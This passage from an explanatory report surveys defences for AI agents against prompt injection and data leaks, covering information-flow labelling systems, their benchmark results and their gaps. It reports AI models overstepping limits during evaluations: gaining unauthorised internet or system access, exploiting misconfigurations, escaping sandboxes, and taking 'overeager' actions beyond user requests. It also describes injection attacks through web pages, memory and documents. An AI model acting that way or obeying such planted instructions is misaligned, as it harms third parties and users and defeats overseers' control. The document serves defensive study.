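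A prompt also can't stop anything that happens before it appears. Anthropic received reports of three such vulnerabilities between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, Claude Code ran a command from a downloaded project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings.

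### The limits of model-level defences

Anthropic tested the hostile prompt that an employee had pasted into Claude Code, and it stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Every attempt used the same text, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably, not that 96% of such attacks would. The exercise is more useful for showing where the model's defences don't apply. They are meant to catch actions that conflict with what the user wants, so they didn't cover an instruction that came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

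A boundary could have stopped this attack without the need to judge anyone's intentions. A network rule could have blocked the outside server, or a file rule could have blocked access to the credentials. Cowork's virtual machine can't access a credentials file unless the user includes it in the selected folder.

The model does much better against instructions hidden in outside text. The attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 come from a benchmark test of an older model, so they don't predict how often a current agent will leak data. But even a low rate matters when many agents read the same text. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing hidden instructions and the single-attempt success rate of about 0.1% held, about ten agents would follow them.

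Anthropic also offers an auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, which makes auto mode practical for everyday work, but it misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which Claude goes further than the user asked. That 17% doesn't measure how many attempts to steal data would get through, but missing about one overeager action in six is too many for a last line of defence. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox.

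### Removing internet access in autumn 2026

Removing the external channel is stricter than any domain list. In autumn 2026 the leading laboratories did this for part of their research. Anthropic's October report described Claude exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

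OpenAI made a similar change to training. In September, one of its research models exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, resumed training on 1 October with more safeguards, and now trains these models without live internet access until its protections improve. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* restated that the company uses sandboxes during research.

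The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also changed its practice and no longer enables internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Before the change, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

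The laboratories worried mainly about models attacking or misusing outside systems, rather than strangers using the models to steal data. Closing the connection prevents both, because a model that can't reach an outside server can't break into it or send it a file. This works without software that determines what the model has read or why it is trying to connect.

However, a company can't rely on having closed the connection if it isn't sure which of its runs are online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it thought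 might have had access. It later discovered more connected runs that this search had missed, and found the fourth case among them.

OpenAI tested its new boundary by having its strongest models attack it. The models found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the results into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Even if nothing reaches the internet, a task that handles private data could pass it to another task with different permissions.

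Working offline also has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, and it has had to build an offline environment for training. A laboratory can accept these drawbacks because its test tasks don't need to reach real customers or current web pages, but an office agent's tasks often do. Cowork can't run at all without a connection to Anthropic's API.

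## Shell commands, memory and paraphrase, where tracking can lose the data

Cowork's virtual machine limits an agent but doesn't record what it has read. Systems that do, such as FIDES and Agent Framework, need each label to stay with its data until the data leaves. They can lose track when a shell command opens files on its own, when an agent saves data that a later run reads, or when a model rewords the data. In 2026 researchers published a system for each problem: FLOWSH, SPA and NeuroTaint.

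### A shell command as a single tool call

A mail tool has a predictable effect, so software can check the recipient and the text before the call. A shell command may start a script that opens dozens of files, then downloads and runs a second script, and the command's text need not mention any of this. A tracker could treat every command as if it reads private and untrusted data, but then it would have to block most commands or ask a person about them.

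Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, track each command while it runs. Several of them also worked on FIDES. FLOWSH puts the command in a sandbox, where a monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file it opens and a proxy handles its network connections. Changes to files go into a temporary layer that other programs can't use yet. The command's label is

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

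where ⊔ combines labels as in FIDES. FLOWSH gives this label to the command's output and to every file the command writes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published work. The agent reads a downloaded paper containing hidden instructions to install a comparison program and run it on the project's design document. FLOWSH asks for approval of the installation, because an untrusted context is about to change files outside the project folder, and the user agrees. Under the rules from the FLOWSH tests, the next command then runs as follows:

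1. The command starts with the context's label, (untrusted, public).
2. The program opens the design document, which is labelled (trusted, {user, research team}). The command's label becomes (untrusted, {user, research team}).
3. The program tries to contact the attacker's server. The rules allow a request only if the command's label is trusted or public, so the proxy doesn't send it.
4. The program writes its comparison to the project folder, where the rules allow untrusted writes. FLOWSH keeps the file and stores the label (untrusted, {user, research team}) with it.

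If the agent opens that file a week later in a new run, the restrictions still apply. FLOWSH attaches the label to the file itself rather than its name, so they also apply if the agent opens the file by another path. Commands can't change the labels, because FLOWSH discards any labels they write.

FLOWSH checks network requests, including those that only fetch a page, before sending them, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. It checks file changes after the command finishes. If any change breaks a rule, the user accepts or rejects all of the command's changes together. The agent can ask to retry a blocked request, but an approval covers only that server and label, for one command. For a lasting exception, an operator can, for example, let data that Alice may read go to her own server.

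### Tests of FLOWSH

Kim and colleagues used 17 office tasks, 19 attacks built on those tasks, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, three times per task. In the attacks, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the hidden text had reached it, so the results don't depend on the model's own resistance. The table covers the office tasks:

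| Protection | Completed, with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Sandbox based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels that treat all shell output as private and untrusted | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
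| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

On Terminal-Bench with an approver, the agent completed 67.8% of runs under FLOWSH and needed 0.4 approvals per run. With the sandbox that allows everything, it completed 77.5% and needed 9.7 approvals per run.

The reduction in approvals depends partly on the baseline. In the first two sandboxes, the agent needed approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file, so an agent that already runs simple commands without asking would gain less. The evaluation also assumed an ideal approver, who rejected every call that an attack had influenced and allowed all others. Whether real people decide better with FLOWSH's information is untested. But in 39 of 45 attack runs, the first request for approval concerned the attack, so the approver would not yet have been tired by harmless requests.

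Without an approver, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that needed only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and private data, Willison's first two conditions, so an unattended agent would fail at most work of this kind.

The configuration also helps explain why no attack succeeded. Each attack tried to either send out private data or change one of a few files that run code automatically, and the rules protected those files. An attacker who altered ordinary source code in the project folder would break no rule, and the user might later run that code outside FLOWSH. The configuration also treated package registries as trusted. If a user asks for a package that turns out to be malicious, and the run has read nothing untrusted, the package could send private files anywhere. An operator can prevent this by removing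 the exception for trusted contexts, but more actions would then need approval.

A shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second with FLOWSH, versus less than 0.1 seconds in the sandbox that allows everything. Completed tasks took 17 to 34% longer and used 17 to 55% more tokens. FLOWSH stops every process when its command ends, so an agent can't start a server and leave it running. This restriction accounted for 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs with an approver.

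FLOWSH gives everything from one server the same label, so it can't distinguish a private GitHub repository from a public one. It also trusts programs outside the sandbox, which could remove a file's label. In the tested configuration, a file without a label counts as untrusted and readable only by the user. Losing a label would therefore make FLOWSH block some actions needlessly, but it wouldn't cause a private file to be treated as public, which can happen with Agent Framework's default.

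### Data saved for a later run

Many agents keep notes and results outside ordinary files, in a memory that they search at the start of a new task. The flags in Omnigent and Open Edison apply to one session, so they don't follow data into this memory. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, but an attacker has put a different account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent finds the number in its memory, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger.

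The origin is even harder to recover if a model wrote the note. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an attacker who places harmless-looking text in several sources and waits for the agent to combine it in a summary. The agent saves the summary as its own work. A digital signature on the summary would correctly identify the agent as the writer but wouldn't record the sources.

Whether labels survive this step depends on the implementation. Ouyang and Hou argue that planners such as FIDES don't preserve them. But the paper that introduced FIDES, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives a model's output the labels of everything the model read, and gives the same labels to any data a tool then stores. The label is lost only if the software fails to save it with the note or load it in the next run.

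For each result, SPA saves the value, its label, and a description such as "details of the Acme invoice". When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives the descriptions but not the values. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and can include a step that retrieves a saved value. Ordinary software then checks the whole plan. A value may go to a tool only if the tool is cleared for the value's level of confidentiality and the value is as trustworthy as the tool requires.

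On Tuesday, the planning model would write a plan to retrieve the invoice, have a quarantined model extract the account number, and pay. The invoice is still untrusted, so the account number is too, and the payment tool requires trusted input. SPA rejects the plan before the first step runs. It doesn't give the planning model a reason or a second try, because a model that could keep revising might eventually find a version that passes.

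### Branches and loops

Because SPA has the whole plan in advance, it can also catch some leaks that FIDES permits, such as the message that sent a contractor one of two public pages depending on a salary.

SPA handles this with a program-counter label, written pc, which records the data that determined whether a step runs. A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ has the label

ℓ(step) = pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

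and inside a branch or loop, pc becomes

pc′ = pc ⊔ ℓ(condition or list)

In the contractor example, the condition uses the salary, so pc′ is private for both branches. The mail tool accepts only public data for an outside address, so SPA rejects the plan whichever page it would have sent. SPA also treats every step in a loop over a private list as private. If a plan sent one harmless message for each record, the number of messages would reveal the length of the list.

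This analysis is possible because the planning language is restricted. It has six types of step, no arithmetic and only simple comparisons. The model also has to write out every branch before the tools return anything, so it can't change its approach if the data is unexpected.

A small gap remains because SPA stops a plan if a tool fails or a value has the wrong format. If a private value caused the failure, someone expecting a later public message could learn something from its absence.

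### SPA's results

*SPA* reports tests on AgentDojo and on a new version called AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. The model was GPT-5.4 nano, a small one, so the completion rates may understate what a stronger model would achieve. Each setting had 949 attack runs. The completion rates are for runs without an attack:

| Test | Flow check | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
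|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan before reading any untrusted text stopped nearly every attack by itself. Only four attacks succeeded on AgentDojo without the flow check, but three of them made unauthorised payments and the fourth changed a password. The flow check stopped all four but cut the completion rate by almost half. The remaining 0.2% on AgentDojo-MQ is about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

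With the flow check on, later plans used the right result from memory in 89.9% of cases where one had been saved. Counting cases where the earlier request saved nothing as failures lowers the rate to 73.4%. The tests provide little evidence about attacks through memory, because the attacks were written for single requests and few of them could have taken effect later. Only 0.6% succeeded even when the planning model could read the saved values directly, which SPA is designed to prevent.

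SPA cannot endorse untrusted data, so it rejects payment of genuine invoices as well as forged ones. Its developers suggest adding endorsement after an explicit check. For example, software could compare the account number with a list of approved suppliers and, if it matches, mark only that number as trusted. SPA would still check every payment and reject any to an attacker's account.

SPA also relies on correct labels for its tools, including those that store data. Suppose a plan uses one tool to save private text in a shared file, and a later plan reads the file with another tool. SPA keeps labels for results in its own memory, but it labels the file's contents according to the second tool's policy. If that policy labels the contents public, SPA treats the private text as public. To prevent this, the operator has to make the reading tool's label at least as strict as the label of any data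 the saving tool accepts, or use labels stored with the files, as FLOWSH does.

Ouyang and Hou restrict less of the memory by estimating how strongly each note depends on its sources. In their system, a note inherits the untrusted label if a chain of strong links connects it to an outside source, and software blocks sensitive actions based on that note. The threshold for a strong link is difficult to set. In one simulation, links weakened with each rewriting. A threshold of 0.30 was low enough for one rewriting, but a system that allows five would need 0.10 or less. If the threshold is too high, an attacker's text could lose its label because the agent has summarised it several times.

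### Paraphrase and influence

Paraphrase defeats software that looks for the data itself, but not a system that labels everything a model writes after reading private data. GitHub's scanner for access tokens and the guard in MCPHunt, which searched for planted values, would both miss a secret that a model had described in new words. They would also miss a web page that persuades an agent to contact a particular server if none of the page's text appeared in the request.

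NeuroTaint, which *Ghost in the Agent* introduces, looks for such flows in the log of a completed run. The operator lists the tools that bring in outside data and those that can have harmful effects. For each use of a harmful tool, NeuroTaint goes back through the log to the outside data that could have reached it, and applies these tests until one succeeds:

1. It searches the call for a unique marker that it added to the outside text, where it could add one.
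2. It measures how much of the shorter text also occurs in the longer one. An overlap of 15% is normally enough.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares them. A similarity of 0.60 is normally enough.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the outside text, in case one relevant sentence is buried in a long page.
5. It asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the outside text had been neutral.

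For memory, NeuroTaint saves the origin of each stored note and restores it when the agent retrieves the note, even in a later session.

In the last test, a model predicts whether the call would still have happened with the neutral text, and NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to check. The test replaces only one source at a time. If two web pages contained the same hostile instruction, replacing either would leave the other, and the model might correctly predict both times that the call would still have happened. NeuroTaint could then clear both pages.

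### TaintBench

The same researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside data reaches or influences a harmful tool. In the other half, the agent uses both kinds of tool but no data moves between them. GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and a majority of the runs decided the result. The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a baseline they call FIDES:

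| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Meaning carried through several rewritings | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the agent's choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| All without a flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Similar topic but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint missed 13 flows, most of them after repeated rewriting or a delay in memory. It also wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the outside text. An agent that researches a subject and writes about it will often produce such text, so false alarms could be much more common in practice than 16 in 200.

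The 400 scenarios come from shared templates adapted to each framework, so the count overstates their variety. The false-alarm results may also be too favorable. *Ghost in the Agent* mentions a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these were the policies for scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the scenarios where any alarm would be false. An operator couldn't adjust the threshold this way, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

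### Whether the baseline represents FIDES

The baseline flagged 54% of scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without one, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a flow. Of its 92 misses, 40 came from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing. Those 40 include cases of simple copying, which any working label system should catch, so the cause was more likely how the researchers connected the baseline to these frameworks than a limit of FIDES.

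The baseline also differs from the FIDES design that Costa and colleagues published, whose rules don't depend on copied text. In one example from *Ghost in the Agent*, a hostile search result makes an agent send its research to an outside server, and the paper says FIDES misses this because none of the result's text appears in the request. Under the published rules, if the main model had read the search result, its next call would be untrusted, and a policy requiring a trusted context would block it. If FIDES had hidden the result in a variable, the main model would never have read the instruction.

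Some of the criticism is fair. FIDES can't detect whether private text influenced a message, so it would restrict many of the scenarios in which no flow occurs. An implementation that discarded its labels after each run would also miss flows through memory.

TaintBench therefore doesn't show that FIDES would miss 92 of these 200 flows. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks of unsafe actions by other researchers, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

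### Finding a leak afterwards

FIDES allows or blocks a call before it runs, while NeuroTaint traces where a call's data came from after it has run. If an agent emails a confidential forecast to a stranger, NeuroTaint may identify the source document, but only after the forecast has been sent.

The audit takes little time and compute, averaging 0.25 seconds per run and 457 tokens per question to the language model. An operator could run it before every outgoing call, but it would have let 13 of the 200 flows through, and its last test uses a model that reads text an attacker may have written. *Ghost in the Agent* also tested a second model that decided which flagged flows were unsafe enough to block. With Claude Opus 4.6 as this reviewer, there were no false alarms, but the audit and reviewer together caught only 179 of the 200 flows.

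NeuroTaint needs a complete log, including the model's intermediate reasoning, and it can't audit a tool that the operator forgot to list. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in images or in lookalike characters.

An operator can use the audit to find mistakes in a label system that blocks calls. If the audit finds that a customer's address reached a public comment that the label system allowed, some tool probably has the wrong label or none. The operator can correct or add the label so that the system checks the same route in the next run.

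## Experiments on reducing needless blocks

FLOWSH and SPA keep labels attached to data, and each remaining label can later block something harmless. In 2026, researchers measured how far labels spread through teams of agents and tested several ways to let more work pass the checks.

### Measuring label creep in a simulation

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison simulated groups of agents that share a task. They wanted to know how much label creep an operator could avoid by arranging the agents well, without relaxing any labels.

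Each simulated task consists of tool calls, some of which need the results of earlier ones. The software generates these dependencies at random, divides the calls among the agents and marks some calls as bringing in sensitive data. An agent that receives sensitive data, from its own tool or from another agent, keeps the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The simulation has no way to remove it. The measure of harm is

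utility loss = (calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label) / (all calls)

Suppose a task has five calls, in the order shown below, and only the first brings in sensitive data. One agent could make all five calls, or four agents could divide the work, with one reading payroll, one writing the budget, one searching the web and one handling invitations. Those four could send each other results directly or through a coordinator.

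| Call | One agent | Four agents, direct messages | Four agents, with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll file | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Write an internal budget from it | Sensitive | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Look up hotel prices | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Not sensitive |
| Draft an invitation with the prices | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
| Send the invitation | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
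| Utility loss | 5/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |

The coordinator has already passed on payroll data, so the hotel prices also get a sensitive label on their way to the fourth agent. A rule against sending sensitive data outside would then block the invitation, even though it contains nothing from the payroll file.

The order of the calls also affects the loss. If the agents had dealt with the invitation before anyone opened the payroll file, the loss would have been 2/5 in every column. The simulation therefore runs each task in a sample of up to 10,000 valid orders.

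Some loss is unavoidable because the budget has to use payroll data. Gregory and colleagues calculate the excess loss by subtracting the loss in an ideal network, which directly links all agents that need each other's results and no others. In the example, the coordinator's excess loss is 4/5 − 2/5 = 2/5.

### Links, agents and sensitive tools

Most of the experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the loss of the ideal network. A hierarchy of managers added 4 points, a ring added 3, and a mesh, in which every agent is linked to every other, added none. Across nine layouts, the loss fell as the share of possible links rose (rank correlation −0.96), because more links mean fewer intermediate agents that can pick up a label and pass it on.

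Using more agents also reduced the loss, since each one keeps a separate context. But a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. The researchers use the number of links as a rough measure of how much an operator has to monitor.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, lowered the loss in every layout. This may be the most practical finding, because it requires no extra links. The change helped the ideal network more than the poorly connected ones, so the poorly connected networks' excess loss rose even though their total loss fell.

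Gregory and colleagues also suggest that a sparse random network could do nearly as well as a mesh while using 70% fewer links. Their five-agent experiment provides little evidence for this because the random network that did well was dense. Each link had a 30% chance of being included, but the network happened to get seven of the ten possible links, two more than the ring.

Because the simulation used no language models, the researchers could run it ten million times per layout and change one factor at a time. This makes the comparisons between layouts fairly convincing within the simulation. But it can't show how much work real agents would lose, because real tasks don't have random dependencies and real agents choose what to tell each other.

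The loss also counts calls labelled sensitive that a sensible policy would allow, such as reading the payroll file and writing the internal budget in the example. In the experiments where ten of the 20 calls were sensitive, the loss could never fall below 50%. Because some loss remains even in the ideal network, Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need ways to relax labels. The conclusion is plausible, but some of that loss comes from calls that use sensitive data, and the simulation doesn't separate these from calls that only inherited a label.

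### Dropping the labels of inputs that didn't matter

Often, much of what a model has read doesn't influence its output, but the context label covers it anyway. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that the model needed. Their software first runs the model on everything. It then looks for a smaller set of inputs, with a less restrictive label, that satisfies

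U(all inputs) − U(smaller set) ≤ λ

Here U measures how well the model predicts its original answer from the given inputs, and λ is the largest drop in U the operator will tolerate. If the software finds such a set, it runs the model again on that set alone and returns the new answer with the less restrictive label. In over 85% of cases in tests on agent conversations, this gave a more permissive label than asking the model to predict the label.

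The new label is trustworthy because the model writes the final answer in a second run, without reading the removed inputs, so it can't copy anything from them. A poor estimate may make the answer worse, but it won't let the model include a removed secret. The removed inputs can still affect which version the user gets, which is a small implicit flow. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use a similar method, but they left it out for simplicity.

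*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) masks irrelevant text in the history before the model makes its next call. Either a second language model or a small trained network picks the relevant parts. If the labels on the remaining text still break a policy, the software asks the user. On AgentDojo, this stopped every attack that violated the policies and reduced task performance by less than 2%.

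### How Sightline estimates influence

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the second run. It lets the model read everything, keeps the original output, and drops labels afterwards based on an estimate. This takes less compute, but the resulting label is only as accurate as that estimate.

The estimate uses attention, the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier text. A model has many attention heads (1,152 in Qwen3-8B, the main model in the tests), and each assigns weights to the earlier tokens that add up to one. For an input S, Sightline calculates how much of a head's attention goes to that input:

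m(S) = sum of the weights aᵢ for all tokens i in S

Sightline records the average and peak of this value while the language model generates its output, and the input's share of total attention to the prompt. A simple statistical model, trained on calls whose influences are already known, combines the figures from all the attention heads into one score. Sightline drops the input's label if the score is low enough.

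The training is necessary because attention alone can be misleading. Xu and colleagues prove that an attention head can attend strongly to an input without using it. In their example call, the model read a delimiter (a marker that separates pieces of text), but only the user's query affected the answer.

To set the cut-off, the operator chooses the share of real influences that Sightline may miss, written α. The operator then collects n groups of example calls, takes one real influence from each, and sorts them by score. The cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where

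k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 199 groups and α at 5%, k is 10, so Sightline drops a label only if its score is below the tenth-lowest score. If new calls come from the same distribution as the examples, the chance of missing a real influence is at most 5%.

Commercial models don't usually expose their attention weights, so Sightline can run the recorded prompt and output through an open model and use its attention weights instead. When the researchers treated each of four open models as closed in turn, this substitution lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

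### Results on an agent under attack

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 120 steps from AgentDojo runs in which attackers targeted an agent running on Qwen3-8B. With α at 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels that came from inputs with no influence and missed 3.9% of real influences. The best of seven competing methods removed 38.3%, and the others at most 15.7%. A policy that blocked consequential calls with an untrusted label caught all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

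Removing half the needless labels doesn't necessarily remove half the needless blocks, because the policy still blocks a call with two needless untrusted labels if Sightline drops only one. The test didn't measure how many more tasks the agent could finish.

Sightline also can't help when the reply depends on the restricted data. Omnigent's flags blocked a harmless reply to the question about weekend support. The answer comes from the internal document and the request comes from the ticket, so an accurate estimate would keep both labels. It could, however, clear a later reply about a password reset that used neither the document nor the ticket.

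*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), one of the competing methods, makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent an input and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. In a hiring example, a hidden instruction in a CV contributed an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that, under its assumptions, the measure doesn't understate the effect of these tiny changes.

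A larger change to an input can alter a model's answer even when a tiny change doesn't. If a model is certain that a candidate lacks the required experience, slightly altering the CV barely affects the answer, although a different CV would reverse it. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, GIF scored 19 to 34 points below Sightline on the outputs where the models were most confident (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect detection on their own benchmarks of attacks and privacy leaks, so the weakness probably matters most for short, confident decisions.

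### What a missed influence means for security

Under Denning's rule, a result is always at least as restricted as each of its inputs. Sightline can miss an input that influenced the result, so its reliability is an average rather than a guarantee. If 1,000 runs each contained one private fact that influenced an outgoing message, a miss rate of 3.9% would leave about 39 messages without the right label. Some of these would not be leaks, because the recipients would be entitled to the fact. But if the agent saved its output in a file, later runs that read the file would inherit the labeling error.

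The average miss rate can also hide higher rates for some outputs. In a separate analysis, with the overall miss rate set to 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of influences among the most confident fifth of outputs. An operator can reduce this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each level of confidence. When the researchers did this with a target miss rate of 1%, every level met the target, and Sightline still removed 42.5 to 61.0% of the needless labels in calls from open-source programs.

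Deliberate attackers are a harder problem because they don't pick their text at random from the operator's examples. An attacker with a similar model could try many wordings until one steered the agent but received a low score. Xu and colleagues prove that an input can decide an output while receiving almost no attention, although in their Qwen3-8B data they found no input that had real influence with so little attention. AgentDojo's attacks predate Sightline and weren't designed to fool it. Even for attacks of that kind, zero successes out of 34 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

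The policy check is still deterministic for a given set of labels, but the labels are now estimates, and Sightline lowers them without anyone's approval. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that whatever raises the trust level of data must be outside the model's control and hard to manipulate. Sightline's scoring runs separately from the agent, but it relies on how a model reacted to text that an attacker may have written. A cautious operator could use the estimated labels for actions that are easy to undo and keep the full labels for payments and outgoing mail.

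### Planning around the rules

Prudentia, the planner that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, tries to keep the agent from running into blocks rather than estimating influence. In FIDES, the planning model has no information about which policies apply to its tools. It may open an untrusted email when it could have passed the text along unread in a variable, and then be unable to make a payment.

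Prudentia states the policy in each tool's description and tells the model the current context label. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain in a planning step why it needs the contents and which calls it will make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse the contents. If the user agrees, the text counts as trusted and the context label does not change.

Endorsement can save the user many approvals. Suppose a harmless email lists ten chores, each of which needs a tool that runs only in a trusted context. With endorsement, the user answers one question about the email instead of approving ten calls. If the agent only needs to show the user something, it can open the text without asking for endorsement, because no restricted call will follow.

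Kolluri and colleagues use two measures of how much the agent depends on people. If v(τ) is the number of times a person has to step in during run τ, then

approval load = sum of v(τ) over all successful runs

TCR@k = (successful runs with v(τ) ≤ k) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks that an agent finishes alone. The approval load needs some care, because an agent that fails at every difficult task will also have a low load. These are the results on AgentDojo:

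| Model | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | Approval load, FIDES | Approval load, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, compared with one for every two under FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, it completed 80.0% of tasks, about as many as FIDES, so it didn't reduce approvals by giving up on hard tasks. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than without it, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can plan.

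On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment and vote on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the agent never has to read untrusted text for these tasks, and Kolluri and colleagues say that FIDES gets similar results. Because of the extra planning, a task with GPT-4o cost 1.9 to 2.5 times as much under Prudentia as under FIDES.

### What an endorsement lets through

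In Prudentia, deterministic software still checks every call against the policy, so a bad plan leads to more blocks but no new leaks. Only the user can lower an integrity label, although the model chooses when to ask. Nobody can lower a confidentiality label. Kolluri and colleagues left that option out because whether to release private data depends on the situation, and a person can judge that better one call at a time.

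Endorsement can still release private data indirectly, because the FIDES policies allow any message to be sent from a trusted context. In Databricks' demonstration, a ticket asked for revenue figures. If a user endorsed that ticket, the context would stay trusted, and the agent could then email the figures to the outside mailbox without asking the user again.

An attacker therefore has an incentive to hide a request in a long, plausible text that the user is likely to endorse as a whole. If the email contained an eleventh chore, the agent would carry it out with the other ten, whereas separate approvals would at least have shown it to the user. The AgentDojo tests assumed that a person would stop every attack, so they don't measure this risk. An operator could reduce it by applying the reader check in trusted contexts too, as Microsoft's Teams policy does, so that endorsing a text no longer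 gave permission to release data.

### Ways to continue after a block

The designers of APPA accept that some calls will fail the check, and define in advance how a blocked agent may continue. *APPA* describes a check in two stages. Before a call, the software works out

label after the call = current label ⊔ declared label of what the tool reads

where ⊔ combines labels as in FIDES, and it applies the policy to the result. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test, a tool fetches a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer. A check of the current label alone would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read anything private yet. APPA includes the packet's label and blocks the call before the email goes out. In the second stage, it checks the data the tool actually returned before the model reads it.

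If a call breaks a rule about recipients or trust, reading more data can never fix it, because each reading can only make the label more restrictive. APPA therefore searches the exceptions that the operator has registered and tells the agent which ones would work. It also warns the agent before a read that would restrict its later actions. The main routes are these:

| Route | Example | Effect on the run's label |
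|---|---|---|
| Complete a required step | Record a legal clearance before sending contract terms | None |
| Get a ruling on this exact call | A manager approves one refund | None, and the ruling can't be reused |
| Clean the data | Remove personal details from a staff record | The cleaned copy can have a less restrictive label |
| Read in a separate branch | Read a public issue and return only its number and severity | The main run can keep its label |
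| Accept the restriction | Open an internal ticket and give up posting publicly | More restrictive |

A ruling suits the question about weekend support. A support manager could approve the reply to that customer, or a rule could approve it after checking the document against a list of customer-safe files. The approval covers only that exact text and recipient, and it expires once the reply is sent. An endorsement in Prudentia, by contrast, keeps the context trusted for later calls.

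### Tools that are only partly labelled

Operators rarely have labels for every tool on the first day. Where Agent Framework falls back on a default label, APPA postpones the decision. It keeps a known label together with a list of sources whose labels are missing:

(known label, unlabelled sources)

Suppose an agent looks up a customer through an unlabelled tool. The agent can keep using the record as long as no check depends on the missing label. When it tries to post a public comment, APPA must check who may read the record, so it runs a cast, a function the operator registered to assign the missing label. If no suitable cast exists or the cast fails, APPA blocks the comment.

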